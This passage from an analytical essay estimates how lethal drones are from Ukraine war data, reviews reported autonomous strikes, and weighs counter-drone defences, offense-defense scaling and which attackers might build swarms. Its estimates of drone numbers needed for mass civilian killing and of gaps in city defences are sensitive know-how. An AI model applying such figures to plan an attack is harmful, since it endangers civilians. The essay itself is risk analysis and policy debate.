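Other problems could make the 8 per cent estimate too high. Units also get drones from sources other than the ministry, so they may have used well over 3 million. The ministry's statement implies that it delivered about 1.2 million FPVs in 2024, but Ukrainian industry made more than 2 million that year, according to *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI. The casualty count covers strikes by every kind of drone, including reusable ones that can attack many times, while the 3 million covers only FPVs. Units also earn points for each verified strike and spend them on new equipment, so they have a reason to overstate their results. Some of the critically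 wounded also survive. If half of all the soldiers in the count survived, the estimate would fall to 4 per cent for deaths alone.

Based on the battlefield evidence, between 6 and 27 per cent of drones kill or critically wound someone. Aguirre's 50 per cent is about two to eight times too high for the drones now used against soldiers, but the 1 per cent that someone pessimistic about drones' effectiveness might choose looks too low. Each casualty also costs far more than Aguirre's $400 per death. At Choussat's $500 a drone, the 12.5 drones used per casualty cost $6,250, before any spending on pilots or delivery.

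Choussat says that 75 per cent of some types of drone, which he does not name, never reach their targets. That leaves 25 per cent, close to the 27 per cent strike rate. Long-range drones do worse. A RUSI study found that about 10 per cent of Ukraine's reach their targets even when they have saturated or broken through Russian air defences (Militarnyi, *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*). Ukraine's Air Force said it shot down 161 of 186 Russian attack drones, or 87 per cent, on one night in November 2026 (Terajima 2026, *Russian attacks across Ukraine injure 30 over past day*). That figure comes from the defender, and drones that escape the defences can still miss.

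### The 80 per cent figure

People often say that drones cause about 80 per cent of the casualties in Ukraine, and Choussat repeats this without saying who counted. The nearest official statement is Zelensky's, that drones destroy more than 80 per cent of enemy targets, but a target can be a truck or another drone. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine attributes 60 per cent of Russian losses to FPVs alone. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, quotes an electronic warfare specialist who attributed 70 per cent of Ukrainian injuries to FPVs. The specialist's data came from one unnamed medical facility near Pokrovsk and covered attacks along roads.

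Drones plausibly cause 60 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides, but this share is weak evidence of how deadly each drone is. An army that is short of shells and has millions of drones will inflict most casualties with drones, even if nine in ten of them fail.

Between January and mid-July 2026, Ukrainian drones made just over a million verified strikes and killed or seriously wounded about 193,500 soldiers, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). Verified strikes per month had more than doubled since 2025, but serious casualties per month had risen by only about half, from 20,000 to 30,000. Soldiers made up 19 per cent of the targets hit, down from 29 per cent. If Ukraine was making drones at a rate of 8 to 10 million a year in those months, it made 22 to 28 for each serious casualty, up from 17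 in 2025.

Some of this comes from how drones and casualties are counted. The ministry had announced it would award points for more kinds of target during 2026, and production probably rose during the year, so the number of drones per casualty may be somewhat lower than the figures suggest. But the pattern is what one would expect if soldiers hide better as drones multiply. That is a reason to doubt estimates that assume ten times as many drones would kill ten times as many people.

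### Attacks in which software chose the target

A pilot chose the target in nearly all of these strikes. Software has taken over from pilots at scale only for the final approach, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Aguirre's estimate depends on drones that find people by themselves, and the evidence for such drones is a few disputed cases.

The UN panel of experts that described the Libyan case reported in 2021 that the Kargu-2 could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones killed someone while operating that way.

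A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024 became public in June 2026. Ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human approval, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). They killed at least two soldiers, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The only source is the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in impressive results. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account, and its official position is that it does not field such weapons.

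If the account is accurate, two deaths from ten drones is a success rate of 20 per cent, which is within the range for piloted drones, but ten drones are far too few to establish a rate. Kokhanovskyy also said of the area chosen for an attack that "we know everything will be dead", but nobody can check this without knowing how many soldiers were in the area.

The strike in Zaporizhzhia is much better documented. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Later accounts differ over what the AI did. *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026) stresses that the AI selected the object to attack. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) says that the drone miscalculated its flight path and that the civilians were not the target.

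The original New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), shows that both are right. Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, the drone selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. It hit a wall on the way and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three people it had not targeted.

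The drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because nobody approved the final target, but its operators had already narrowed the choice to the objects at one petrol station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's summary, that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", leaves out their choice of location.

The best evidence that no pilot was involved is the drone's code, and the public depends on Ukrainian officials for what it contains. The officials said that they had read the code, which was unencrypted, and found in it the kinds of target the drone was trained to attack. According to Meduza, investigators also found no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. Reporters photographed Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the photographs showed. But the article did not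 show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, and several other types of Russian weapon contain the same computer.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. Earlier, in September 2025, several Ukrainian outlets reported that a Russian drone called the V2U was choosing its own targets and had attacked people at a market. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), a database entry, collects these reports, but the entry gives no death toll and an AI system wrote its summary. If the reports are true, the V2U attacks are closer to the feared use than the Zaporizhzhia strike, because the V2U drones went after people.

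The confirmed toll from autonomous attacks is therefore tiny, at about five deaths even if the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia accounts are both fully accurate. The actual number could be higher. A drone with no link to an operator leaves no video or operator's log, as Small Wars Journal notes, so investigators can rarely prove how it chose its target. Both armies are also still experimenting with these weapons. Ukraine has tested self-targeting drones in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks. Autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use in November 2026, according to the AFP article *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), published by Gulf News.

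### Whether drones have revolutionised war

Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues made the best-known case against a drone revolution in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). They examined fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and rejected three common beliefs: that drones favour the attacker, that they let weak armies match strong ones and that they make close combat unnecessary. Drones were vulnerable to air defence and jamming and needed support from other forces. Calcara and colleagues argued that success still depended on finding the enemy while staying hidden, and that armies without the skills to do this suffered heavy losses with or without drones.

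The 2022 paper's cases mostly involved larger drones in small numbers, before first-person-view (FPV) drones were used on a mass scale. If the official figures are even roughly right, drones now cause most of the deaths on the world's largest battlefield, which few readers of the paper would have predicted. *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Fried's study for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this change a tactical revolution and estimates that about 10,000 drones are used each day. In ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, a discussion with the military analyst Rob Lee, the speakers describe soldiers who spend their time under cover because a drone may attack whenever they go outside.

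The war supports other parts of the argument. RUSI pointed out that Ukraine led the world in small drones in 2025, yet was still taking heavy casualties and slowly losing ground. Justin Bronk, a researcher there, told Forces News that drones increasingly help high-end weapons get through, rather than replacing them. FPV drones also need many highly skilled operators, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and are vulnerable to fog, cold and jamming. A former member of an FPV team wrote in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, of ending the deployment "a bit disillusioned" with the weapon.

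Both sides still seem to be trying to hide from and find each other, but at much closer range and with far heavier losses. Drones have changed how soldiers fight and die without giving either side a quick victory. This debate matters less to the risk of catastrophe than it first appears, because a weapon that fails to win a war against an army that has had years to adapt can still kill very large numbers of people who cannot hide.

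### From soldiers to civilians

The wartime success rate could underestimate the success rate of an attack on a city. Unlike people in an unprepared city, soldiers near the front are spread out, dug in and equipped with jammers and nets. Choussat adds that software for a massacre could be much cruder than software for a battle, because it would not have to tell friend from foe, see through camouflage or find the weak point of an armoured vehicle.

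Other differences would lower the rate. An FPV pilot can recognise a half-hidden soldier and keep trying with one drone after another. Nobody could find 200,000 pilots for Aguirre's attack on a single city, so the drones would have to work without them. But the Zaporizhzhia drone failed to get past a wall. So far, only a few drone platforms have features that let them coordinate as a swarm. At 10,000 drones a day, the war takes 20 days to use as many drones as the attack would, and most of the attack's drones would have to arrive within hours, before people took shelter.

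These differences do not cancel out exactly, and nobody has measured them. The battlefield figures count critical wounds as deaths, which may be fair in a city whose hospitals are overwhelmed. For an attack on a city, 5 to 30 per cent is a more defensible starting point than 50 per cent, provided that the drones can find people at all. At those rates, a million deaths would take 3.3 million to 20 million drones. Russia and Ukraine together made about 8 million in 2025 and planned roughly 14 million for 2026. A state that stockpiled its drones instead of using them at the front could therefore have enough airframes within a few years. It would still lack software that works at that scale and a way to get the drones to their victims together.

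Kherson, a city on the front line, is the closest the war has come to small drones hunting civilians. Human Rights Watch reports that Russian drone pilots there have attacked people who were walking, cycling, driving or riding buses, as well as ambulances and rescue workers. The city council counted at least 30 civilians killed and another 483 injured by drones between 1 May and 16 December 2024. That is about one death a week and 16 injuries for each death, which is terrible for the residents but far below the scale of mass destruction.

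Long-range drones have not caused deaths on that scale either. If half of the 100,000 drones Russia launched in 2025 had each killed one person, 50,000 people would have died. Civilian deaths from all Russian airstrikes, including missile and bomb strikes, number in the thousands. This comparison is a little unfair to Aguirre, since those drones were mostly aimed at buildings and infrastructure, but it shows how misleading it is to convert launches into deaths.

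None of this rules out a massacre, because no attacker has yet sent tens of thousands of small drones into one city at once. Kherson offers some support for Choussat's argument about what follows an attack. The drones struck grocery stores and delivery vehicles, and nearly all the stores in the affected areas closed. They also hit water, gas and power lines and the workers who came to repair them. Drones can evidently cut people off from food and basic services while killing about one person a week. But residents could still leave, so Kherson does not show whether the isolation itself would kill large numbers of people.

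## Judging whether defences keep pace

Defences raise the number of drones an attacker needs. Based on the war in Ukraine, killing a million people would take an estimated 3.3 million to 20 million drones. Defences that stopped half of the drones would double that number, and defences that stopped nine in ten would raise it tenfold, to between 33 million and 200 million. These calculations count some defences twice, because the wartime success rates already reflect the jammers and nets around soldiers. But they show how much the number needed depends on the share of drones a city could stop.

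### The main kinds of defence

A defender first has to detect the drone, with radar, microphones, cameras or heat sensors. Choussat points out that small, low-flying drones are hard to tell from birds and trees on radar. After detecting a drone, the defender has four main ways to stop it.

| Defence | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out or fakes the radio signals a drone uses | The drone needing those signals |
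| Physical barriers | Nets, screens and walls keep drones away from people | Being in place beforehand, without gaps |
| Guns and interceptor drones | Shoot or ram drones, usually one at a time | Early detection, a clear line of fire and enough ammunition |
| Directed energy | Lasers burn single drones, and microwaves damage the electronics of many at once | Electrical power, a clear line of sight and suitable weather |

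Analysts recommend combining these defences. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American airpower think tank, wants air bases to use several kinds of sensor and weapon, backed by nets, decoys and hardened buildings. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS, the Washington think tank where Scharre also works, would use other weapons to "thin the herd" and keep high-powered microwaves as the last line of defence against a swarm, according to Breaking Defense.

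Microwaves are the only weapon in the table that can destroy many drones at once, so their readiness matters. The US Army and Air Force have deployed two microwave systems against swarms, according to The Washington Times (2025). But TheBlaze's *Killer drones have conquered the skies* reports that the US Government Accountability Office found the Army's laser and microwave programmes still in testing. The article also says that RAND, a research organisation, advised in 2025 against making directed energy a near-term priority in Ukraine.

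Jamming has been the most important defence against drones in Ukraine, and autonomy undermines it. A human pilot needs a radio link to see through the drone's camera and send it commands, and a jammer drowns out that link by broadcasting on the same frequencies. If onboard software chooses the target and steers, the drone no longer needs the link. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable also avoid jamming, because their human pilots control them through the cable instead of by radio.

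Jamming would still have some uses. A reader of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* noted that an autonomous drone may rely on satellite navigation. Drones that coordinate as a swarm also have to communicate with each other.

### Whether anyone can defend a city

Scharre doubted the assumption in "Slaughterbots" that no effective defence exists. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, he says small drones are already vulnerable to jamming, microwaves, interceptor drones, nets and bullets. He expects more defences to follow, because people "have an incentive to invest in countermeasures" as the threat grows.

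Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Tegmark replied that such defences cannot cover whole cities. They also called it "at best, wishful thinking" to expect an unregulated arms race in autonomous weapons to make people safer, in a passage that bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes.

Both sides could be right, since nets and guns can protect a base well and still leave most of a city unprotected. In his rejoinder, Scharre himself predicted more attempts to overwhelm defences with numbers, and cited the 2018 drone attack on Russian bases in Syria and an attack on a Saudi-flagged tanker with three remote-controlled boats. The two sides mainly disagree about whether governments will build enough defences in time.

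An incentive to invest in defences does not guarantee enough investment. CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025), from Scharre's think tank, found that the Pentagon had invested in counter-drone systems for nearly a decade, but on too small a scale and with too little urgency. Five months later, Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell still saw critical gaps in detection, response time and affordable interception, according to Small Wars Journal's *CNAS Insights* (2026).

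Those findings are about troops and bases, which armed forces have every reason to protect first. Cities are harder to defend. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also fears slaughterbots, calls city-wide defence a hard research problem, partly because governments cannot put secret equipment in the back of police cars. He wants governments to fund the research early so that factories can produce the equipment quickly when cities need it.

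Choussat's 2026 article makes the most detailed case that cities will stay exposed. Buildings block the line of sight that interceptors and microwave weapons need, and shooting down a drone over a crowded street can hurt the people below. Nets can protect particular roads but not a whole city. Small drones are so cheap that destroying one can easily cost the defender more than the attacker paid for it. A city also has to install its defences in advance, which gives an attacker time to study them.

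The best answer combines two suggestions from LessWrong readers. One argued that small drones have such a short range that they can come from only a limited number of places, so a city could concentrate its defences there. Another suggested that interceptors might be cheaper than the drones they chase because they do not have to fly as far. Together, these ideas reduce the task from covering a whole city to covering its edge. A circular city 20 kilometres across has an area of 314 square kilometres but an edge only 63 kilometres long.

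Choussat replied that interceptors can work, but that an attacker can send everything to one spot and overwhelm the interceptors there. Defending the city's edge also doesn't stop drones already inside it, so the city would still depend on border checks and police work. The readers' answer therefore seems strong against a small force attacking from outside the city, and weaker against a large state.

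Under constant attack, Kherson has put nets over more than 23 kilometres of streets, fitted every municipal vehicle with electronic drone detection and set up mobile teams to shoot drones down, according to flyingpenguin's *Kherson Killer Robots Versus the Four Human Safari Defenses*, a security researcher's blog post. The nets still cover only part of the city. A city far from any war would start with almost none of these defences.

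### Interception rates in Ukraine

The best figures on interception come from Ukraine's reports on its own defences, and they mostly cover long-range drones such as the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran.

| Period | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other long-range drones stopped | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | – | – | 80% |
| March 2026 | – | – | 90% |
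| September 2026 | 55% | – | – |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 77% | 91% | 83% |
| 6 December 2026 (commander's estimate) | 80% | 95–100% | – |

The rise in Ukraine's interception rate between December and March came during record Russian attacks (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Interceptor drones probably account for much of the rise. According to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), they flew nearly 55 per cent more missions in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones.

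Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. In September Ukraine was stopping only 55 per cent of them, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). That month President Zelensky announced a new interceptor that had worked against the jet-powered drones (Defense Express, *Ukraine's New Interceptor Drone Successfully Used Against russian Jet-Powered Shaheds (Video)*).

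By late November the rate had recovered to 77 per cent, or 871 of the 1,126 jet-powered drones launched in a week, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The estimate of 80 per cent comes from Mykhailo Drapatyi, by then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, in Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). Drapatyi also claimed 95 to 100 per cent for ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. A week earlier, his General Staff had counted 91 per cent for Shaheds and decoys together, so his higher figure may describe nights when the defences did well.

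These percentages overstate the recovery. By late September Russia had launched 2,730 jets that month and about 1,230 had got through, or 40 to 50 a day. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 got through in the November week, or 36 a day. The share that got through had halved, but the daily number had fallen by no more than about a quarter because Russia was launching so many more. Russia may not be able to sustain the November pace, which would use about 4,800 jets a month. UNN's *Україна перехоплює до 99% російських ударних дронів, але ворог готує нову загрозу* puts its planned output at up to 3,000 a month.

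Small drones matter more for a massacre, and there is no comparable interception rate for them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports that Ukraine also neutralised more than 43,000 "tactical-level" drones that month, but not how many Russia launched. Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones a year, or about 600,000 a month, so 43,000 would be 7 per cent of a month's output. The real interception rate is probably higher, since Russia does not launch every drone in the month it makes it, and frontline troops may stop many that the air force never counts. Still, it would be a mistake to apply the 80 or 90 per cent rate for Shaheds to a swarm of small drones.

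### What an interception costs

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends. In August 2026, Delo.ua's *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"* put the price of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, a Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million and an interceptor drone at about $1,000. If each weapon destroyed one Shahed, the defender would spend $80 to $200 for each dollar Russia spent if it used Patriots, but only 2 to 5 cents if it used interceptor drones. Even if it took five interceptor drones to destroy one Shahed, the defender would spend at most 25 cents.

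Defenders can also run out of expensive missiles. Livingstone (2026) reports in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* that the United States and its allies used more than 800 Patriot missiles in three days of the war with Iran, more than Ukraine had received in four years. Iran was firing ballistic missiles as well as drones, so cheap interceptors could not have replaced all of the Patriots.

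Jet-powered drones have made defence more expensive again. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) cites a Ukrainian war charity as saying that destroying one costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon. F-16 fighters shoot down 40 per cent of the jet drones, but Drapatyi said that missiles for the F-16s were in short supply. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told Radio NV that engineers could design interceptors fast enough, but that mass-producing them affordably was a major hurdle (NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*). The jet drones also cost Russia several times as much as the older ones.

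The ratio is worse for the defender when the attacking drones are small. Even if $1,000 interceptors never missed, the defender would spend $2 for every dollar the attacker spent on Choussat's $500 drones, and $10 for every dollar spent on Aguirre's hypothetical $100 drones. A government might pay that to save lives, but it would also have to buy interceptors for all the other places the attacker could have chosen.

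### When more spending helps the attacker, and when it helps the defender

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens to that balance when both sides invest more. Earlier writers had often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences would need $6 million to overcome $2 million.

Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws. In both models, as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first by concentrating on places where the defence is thin, but the defender benefits later by eventually covering every such place. Their example is the Maginot Line, which France did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had had twice the resources, France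 might have closed it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model is easy to adapt to drones. Suppose a defender has ten sites to protect and doesn't know which ones the attacker will choose, so it divides its interceptor drones equally between them. Each interceptor stops two attacking drones. At most 1,000 drones from each side can usefully operate at one site. Both sides have the same number of drones, and the attacker strikes as many sites as it can with 1,000 drones each. The ten sites and the two-to-one ratio come from Garfinkel and Dafoe, while the drone numbers are illustrative.

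| Drones on each side | Interceptors at each site | Sites attacked | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

With 2,000 drones on each side, for example, the interceptors stop 400 of the 1,000 attackers at each of two sites, so 1,200 get through in total. Doubling both forces from 1,000 to 2,000 helps the attacker, but doubling them again to 4,000 helps the defender. Once each side has 5,000, every site has enough interceptors to stop the largest attack that can fit there, so buying more drones doesn't help the attacker.

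This later phase never arrives if any of the following is true:

- Full coverage still leaks. If each interceptor stopped only 0.8 attackers on average, 200 drones would get through at every fully defended site, or 2,000 across all ten.
- The attacker can crowd any number of drones into one site. It would then send them all to one place, where they would meet only a tenth of the interceptors. However much both sides spent, 80 per cent would get through. With 100 sites, 98 per cent would.
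- The number of sites keeps growing. Protecting 1,000 sites to the same standard would take 500,000 interceptors, and an attacker who only wants to kill civilians can choose almost any town or crowd.
- The defender stops matching the attacker's spending before it has covered every site.
- The attack comes without enough warning to launch the interceptors.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably never reaches the later defensive phase. Interceptors sometimes miss, and huge numbers fired at once would get in each other's way. If each attacking missile meets one interceptor that works 80 per cent of the time, about 20 missiles out of 100 get through, and about 200 out of 1,000. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call a later defensive phase for swarms "plausible but far from certain".

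Their swarm scenario, however, was an attack on a single military target, such as an aircraft carrier and its escorts. A city is much larger and has far more places to protect. Choussat's point about sending everything to one spot also applies to the case where crowding has no limit. In practice there must be a limit, but nobody has published a measurement of it for drones over a city.

### What AI changes

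AI and robotics can make drones cheaper, which gives both sides more of them. In the table, that helps the attacker if each side starts with 1,000 drones and the defender if each starts with 3,000. AI can also change how well the drones perform. If better software let each interceptor stop three attackers instead of two, the defender would be safe with about 3,300 drones on each side instead of 5,000. If better attack drones meant each interceptor stopped only one, the defender wouldn't be safe until each side had 10,000, and the largest number of attackers that could get through would rise from 1,200 to 2,500.

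Better perception has already helped defenders. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes how Ukraine connected its interceptor drones to a network of radars, microphones and cameras. Software guided each interceptor on its final approach, so the operator only had to launch it towards the target.

However, Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armed forces have rarely used fully automatic air defences in war, and that Patriot systems were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. A city would need to be even more careful, because its defences would have to avoid hitting airliners, ordinary drones and residents. Someone planning a massacre doesn't need to take such care, so the same improvement in software may be useful to the attacker sooner.

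AI can do less to increase warning time. An ordinary Shahed flies at 150 to 180 kilometres an hour and takes about two hours to cover 300 kilometres. At 650 kilometres an hour, the top speed Rakhmanin gave for the jets, the same flight takes less than half an hour. A small attack drone's battery usually lasts about 15 minutes, so a defender would have less time than that even after seeing it take off. Better recognition could at least keep defenders from wasting the warning they get. In January 2024, a drone killed three soldiers in Jordan. American forces had detected it long before it struck but dismissed it as "possibly birds or trash", according to The Washington Times.

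### Signs of which phase holds

Five signs would help to show whether more drones on both sides currently favour the attacker or the defender:

1. The number of drones that get through. If it falls while both sides deploy more, the defender is probably in the later phase. A rising interception rate is not enough.
2. The full cost of each interception, including misses, compared with the price of the drone it destroys.
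3. The weapons that do most of the work. Factories can make cheap interceptors in large numbers, but not fighter aircraft or Patriot missiles.
4. The time it takes defenders to recover when the attacker introduces a new kind of drone.
5. The protection and warning that cities have before anyone attacks them.

Ukraine seemed close to the defender's phase against long-range drones in spring 2026, when cheap interceptors were destroying thousands of them and Russian launches then declined. Jet-powered drones reversed this within weeks. Six months later, Ukraine was stopping four in five of the jet-powered drones but still relying heavily on F-16s. A defender can evidently reach this phase against one weapon and then lose it when the attacker introduces another.

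Attackers still seem to have the advantage when they use small drones against civilians. Interceptors cost more than the drones, there is little time to launch them, and few cities have any in place. That could change if interceptors became much cheaper and governments installed them around cities in peacetime, but governments would have to pay for protection against an attack that has never happened.

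## Asking who would use such weapons and what restrains them

How much a city should spend on defences depends on who might attack it. The table applies success rates of 5 to 30 per cent, the range suggested by the war in Ukraine, to the number of drones each kind of attacker might gather. The totals are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because they leave out defences and assume that drones can find people without a pilot's help.

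| Attacker | Drones | Deaths | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | 1,000 | 50–300 | Obtaining so many without the police noticing |
| Small or isolated state | 200,000 | 10,000–60,000 | Retaliation |
| Great power | 4 million | 200,000–1.2 million | Retaliation, and little need for another way to destroy cities |
| Government attacking its own people | 200,000–4 million | 10,000–1.2 million | Soldiers who refuse, unless machines replace them |

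Kallenborn uses 1,000 drones as a working threshold for mass destruction, which is more than 30 times the highest count of drones in the 2018 attack on Russian bases in Syria. Aguirre's example of an attack on one city uses 200,000 drones. Ukraine made about 4 million drones in 2025.

### Terrorist groups

Some terrorists clearly want to kill as many people as they can, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter people who expect to die. But they lack the capacity. Maas and colleagues judged that non-state groups could not reach a global scale, and the newer production figures don't change that, because they come from states that can draw on whole industries. Even killing roughly 3,000 people, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did, would take 10,000 to 60,000 drones. At $1,000 for a drone that can find its own target, those would cost $10 million to $60 million, not including delivery.

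Kyle Bogosian, a former artillery soldier who has written two long defences of autonomous weapons for the effective altruism movement, doubts that they would help terrorists much. In the comments on the first defence, one reader predicted that such weapons could become the cheapest form of terrorism within a decade. The reply was that a bullet costs 25 cents. The reader answered that the main cost of a shooting is the labour, which autonomous weapons reduce. This is Aguirre's point about how few people an attack requires. It seems right, but needing fewer people only helps a group that already has the drones.

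Bogosian also argued that terrorists would struggle to get military targeting software, since insurgents in Syria never used the US Army's command software. One of Aguirre's readers thought this kind of barrier would not last, because universities, makers of farm drones and Amazon are working on the same navigation problems. Aguirre accepted that determined people would eventually get such weapons, but did not expect amateurs to build a weapon of mass destruction. He worried more that states would make or buy large numbers and then lose some or pass them on, as Syria passed weapons to Hezbollah. If he is right, the terrorist threat depends largely on what governments build.

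### Small or isolated states

Choussat thinks weak states may want drone swarms as a deterrent, and they could afford them. At $2,000 per drone, including delivery, 200,000 drones would cost $400 million, far less than a country's first nuclear weapon. Aguirre and one of his sharpest critics agreed that smaller states pose a far greater risk than terrorist groups for attacks that kill more than a thousand people.

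A swarm would be a poor substitute for a nuclear deterrent, though. Small drones cannot fly far, so they might threaten a neighbour's border cities but not a distant great power. The enemy could also weaken the threat over time by installing defences, or try to destroy the stockpile before launch. And since no swarm has devastated a city, an enemy might not believe the threat. Still, a government that only wants to make a neighbour hesitate may think a swarm is worth $400 million.

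The risk that such weapons will be used depends on whether the victim could identify the attacker. Aguirre expects autonomous weapons to be harder to trace than other weapons, which would weaken deterrence. His critic asked whether there had been any unclaimed drone attacks, and pointed out that uncertainty about who attacked might also prevent hasty retaliation. Aguirre's worry is more convincing for an assassination than for a massacre, because few governments could assemble 200,000 drones and fewer still would have a reason to attack a given city.

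### Great powers

The great powers are the most able to build AI weapons that could kill on a massive scale, but they have the least need for them because several can already kill millions of people with nuclear weapons. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An attack on another nuclear power would risk nuclear retaliation whether the attacker used nuclear warheads or drones.

Deterrence gives much less protection to countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Russian drone pilots have hunted civilians in Kherson, killing about one person a week in 2024, yet Russia makes enough drones to kill many more. It may have held back because it needed the drones and pilots at the front, because few drones could work without pilots, or because its leaders saw no gain in a massacre. The figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a large stockpile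 and some willingness to kill civilians do not always lead to a massacre.

### Governments and their own people

A government attacking its own people has advantages that a foreign attacker lacks. It controls the territory, so distance and warning time matter less, and the victims have no air defences and no way to retaliate. But it usually needs soldiers and police who are willing to carry out its orders. Bogosian cites Sudan and Armenia, where defections from the armed forces helped revolutions that began in 2018, and Bolivia, where the police and army made President Evo Morales step down in 2019.

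Bogosian nevertheless expects states with autonomous weapons to murder slightly fewer of their own citizens. He argues that few of the killers objected in the worst mass killings of the twentieth century, so machines would have changed little. He also argues that machines would not rape, take revenge or go beyond their orders, as soldiers and militias often do. One sympathetic reader thought he badly underestimated what authoritarian rulers could do with such weapons. Bogosian conceded that democracies would be less likely to use them for policing, so any gain in stability would go disproportionately to bad regimes.

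The 1994 genocide in Rwanda supports part of each argument. Killers armed mostly with machetes, clubs and guns murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. A government therefore doesn't need advanced weapons to kill on that scale, but the organisers did need a very large number of willing participants. Autonomous weapons would make the most difference to a government that wanted a massacre but couldn't find enough people to commit it. Even a massacre of more than a million people within one country would not be a global catastrophe by Maas and colleagues' definition, which is one reason discussions of catastrophic risk can overlook it.

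### Whether selective weapons would be used more readily

Aguirre argues that states would use anti-personnel swarms more readily than other weapons of mass destruction, because swarms can pick their victims and leave the territory fit to live in. Chemical weapons offer a partial test, since they also leave buildings standing. Despite this advantage, Germany and its main enemies in the Second World War did not use their large stocks of gas on each other's armies, which could have retaliated. Iraq used gas in the 1980s against Kurdish civilians, who could not respond in kind, during a campaign that killed 50,000 to 100,000 people by various means. If drone swarms followed the same pattern, the likely victims would be minorities and weak neighbours.

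Unlike gas, drone swarms can select their targets. Israel's Lavender system shows how a state can turn surveillance into a list of targets. According to *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, Lavender used data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and produced a list of more than 37,000 people. The army approved its use after a random sample showed an error rate of 10 per cent. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The case suggests that an attacker who wanted to select victims by group would need good records as much as good drones, but might act before the records were accurate.

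Aguirre's critic replied that more precise weapons have not made countries much more willing to go to war. Aguirre answered that he expects wider use less because of precision than because an attacker risks less money and no soldiers, and is harder to identify. He cited American drone strikes as a case where lower risk led to more violence, if not to more wars. That example is good evidence about small strikes but little evidence about whether a government would order tens of thousands of deaths, since the main risks of doing so are political.

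### The case that autonomous weapons do more good than harm

Bogosian concludes more broadly that autonomous weapons are more likely to be good than bad, though he thinks neutrality is also reasonable. His main argument answers the worry that leaders will start more wars if they don't have to risk soldiers. Suppose machines replace every soldier on both sides and only civilians still die. If civilians now make up half of all war deaths, each war would kill half as many people, and wars would have to become more than twice as frequent for total deaths to rise. If civilians make up three-quarters, wars would have to become more than a third more frequent.

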